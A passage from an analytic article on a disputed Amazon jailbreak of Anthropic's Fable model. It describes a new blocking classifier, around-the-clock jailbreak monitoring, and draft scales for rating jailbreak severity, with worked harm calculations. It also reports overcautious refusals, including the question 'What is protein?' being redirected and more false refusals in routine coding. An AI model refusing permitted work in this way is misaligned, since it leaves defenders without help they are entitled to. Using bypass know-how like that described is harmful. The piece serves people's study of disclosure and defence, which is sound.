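Moussouris does not accept that Amazon found a bypass at all. Defenders have to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, so in her view Fable was working as it should. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to Fortune's *'Fix this code'*. They accepted that Anthropic's best models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but argued that other models can too.

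AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that even narrow jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk fields, and gives the alleged Fable jailbreak as an example. The general point is sound, since an attacker with one goal may need only one kind of help. It applies less clearly to Fable if that help was already available elsewhere.

### The return and its cost to defenders

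Before the return, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The company reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. A new team will monitor jailbreak reports around the clock, and outside researchers can submit jailbreaks they find.

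When the new classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 was among the models that found the same flaws in Amazon's samples, so the repair did little to keep those flaws from an attacker. It may still help with flaws that only Fable can find. The 99% figure is for the technique in Amazon's report, and an adaptive attacker would try other wordings.

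Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier produces more false refusals in routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. The safeguards were already so strict that, on the day after launch, the question "What is protein?" sent a user to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris points out that most organisations that need AI's help will never qualify for Mythos. They have to defend themselves with a model that redirects some of their requests to a weaker one, while attackers can use foreign models that US orders don't cover.

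### Five measures of a bypass

The arguments over Fable turn on five properties of a bypass.

| Measure | A bypass is worse if | Amazon's bypass of Fable |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | It works for many kinds of harmful request | It found flaws in code and produced one exploit |
| Added harm | Attackers cannot get the same help elsewhere | Little or none, on Anthropic's tests |
| Skill needed | A beginner can use it | The wording was simple, but the scripts took several manual steps |
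| Ease of repetition | Anyone who hears of it can repeat it | Easy until the new classifier |
| Later layers | Nobody notices or responds in time | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because neither of Anthropic's statements mentions whether its monitoring had noticed Amazon's tests.

Added harm matters most, because a bypass that gives attackers nothing new does no damage however broad or easy it is. For one attacker with one target,

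added harm = (chance of success with the bypass − chance without it) × damage.

The chance without the bypass depends on what other tools exist, so the same bypass can become less serious over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw just before then would have been severe, but today it would add nothing because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

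A drawback of this measure is that if one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, other developers have less reason to fix bypasses of their own models, because those bypasses now add less harm. Each developer can truthfully argue that its own bypass makes no difference, even if fixing all of them would leave attackers worse off.

### Attempts at a common scale

Software engineers have long had a standard scale for the severity of security flaws, but AI developers had none for jailbreaks when the Fable dispute began. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale developed with partners. It rates a jailbreak from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) by adding scores for four things: how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Each level is several times as serious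 as the one below.

If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops and the rating is 0. On Anthropic's test results, Amazon's bypass would get this lowest rating, unsurprisingly, since Anthropic drafted the rule after the dispute. In other cases, assessors can raise the calculated rating, for instance if no quick repair is possible, but they can't lower it. The four scores don't account for whether later layers acted, so a jailbreak that monitoring catches within an hour gets the same rating as one that goes unnoticed for months. This makes the scores better suited to rating a technique than to deciding whether to withdraw a model.

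The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, has since released version 1.0 of a similar framework. Tom's Hardware notes in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that it strongly resembles Anthropic's draft, but could not confirm a connection. The Forum scores four similar properties from 0 to 3 and gives the most weight to what a jailbreak adds to existing tools. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, so developers and governments still have no agreed scale.

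### Two bypasses and two attackers

Two hypothetical jailbreaks show why it is difficult to give a jailbreak a single rating. The first only gets a model to help break into one outdated type of website, but anyone can copy it from a public forum. The second is universal, but a team of experts needs several months to find it, and using it takes some skill.

On the Forum's four scales, the narrow jailbreak might score 1 for what it adds, 0 for scope, 3 for ease of use and 3 for ease of discovery. The universal one might score 3, 3, 1 and 0. Both total 7. The universal one would probably rank higher because what a jailbreak adds gets extra weight, but whether that ranking is right depends on the assumed attacker.

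Suppose first that the attackers are 10,000 amateurs who could not break into anything on their own. The narrow jailbreak gives each of them a 1% chance of doing $20,000 of damage, for an expected total of

10,000 × 0.01 × $20,000 = $2 million.

None of them can find the universal jailbreak, so it adds nothing. Now suppose that the attacker is one expert team. It can already break into outdated websites, so the narrow jailbreak adds nothing. The team has a 50% chance of finding the universal jailbreak, which would raise its chance of a $100 million attack from 20% to 30%. The expected added harm is

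0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) × $100 million = $5 million.

| Assumed attacker | Harm added by the narrow jailbreak | Harm added by the universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 amateurs | $2 million | $0 |
| One expert team | $0 | $5 million |

A developer who plans only for amateurs should fix the narrow jailbreak first, while one who plans for the expert team should worry more about the universal jailbreak. Anthropic's draft is closer to the second view, because it gives its highest score for added capability to jailbreaks that help experts. If the team sold or published its method, the universal jailbreak would become the more serious one for amateurs too, because amateurs could use it to do everything the narrow one allows and more.

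Later layers also help more against the amateurs, because the developer can read the public forum too. If the amateurs' attacks would have been spread evenly over a year and the developer blocks the method after a week, the expected damage falls from $2 million to about $38,000. Repair helps much less against the expert team, which needs only one successful attack and can keep its method private.

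Some narrow jailbreaks may be more useful to experts than to amateurs. If a team can carry out every step of an attack except one, a narrow jailbreak that covers that step helps the team as much as a universal one would.
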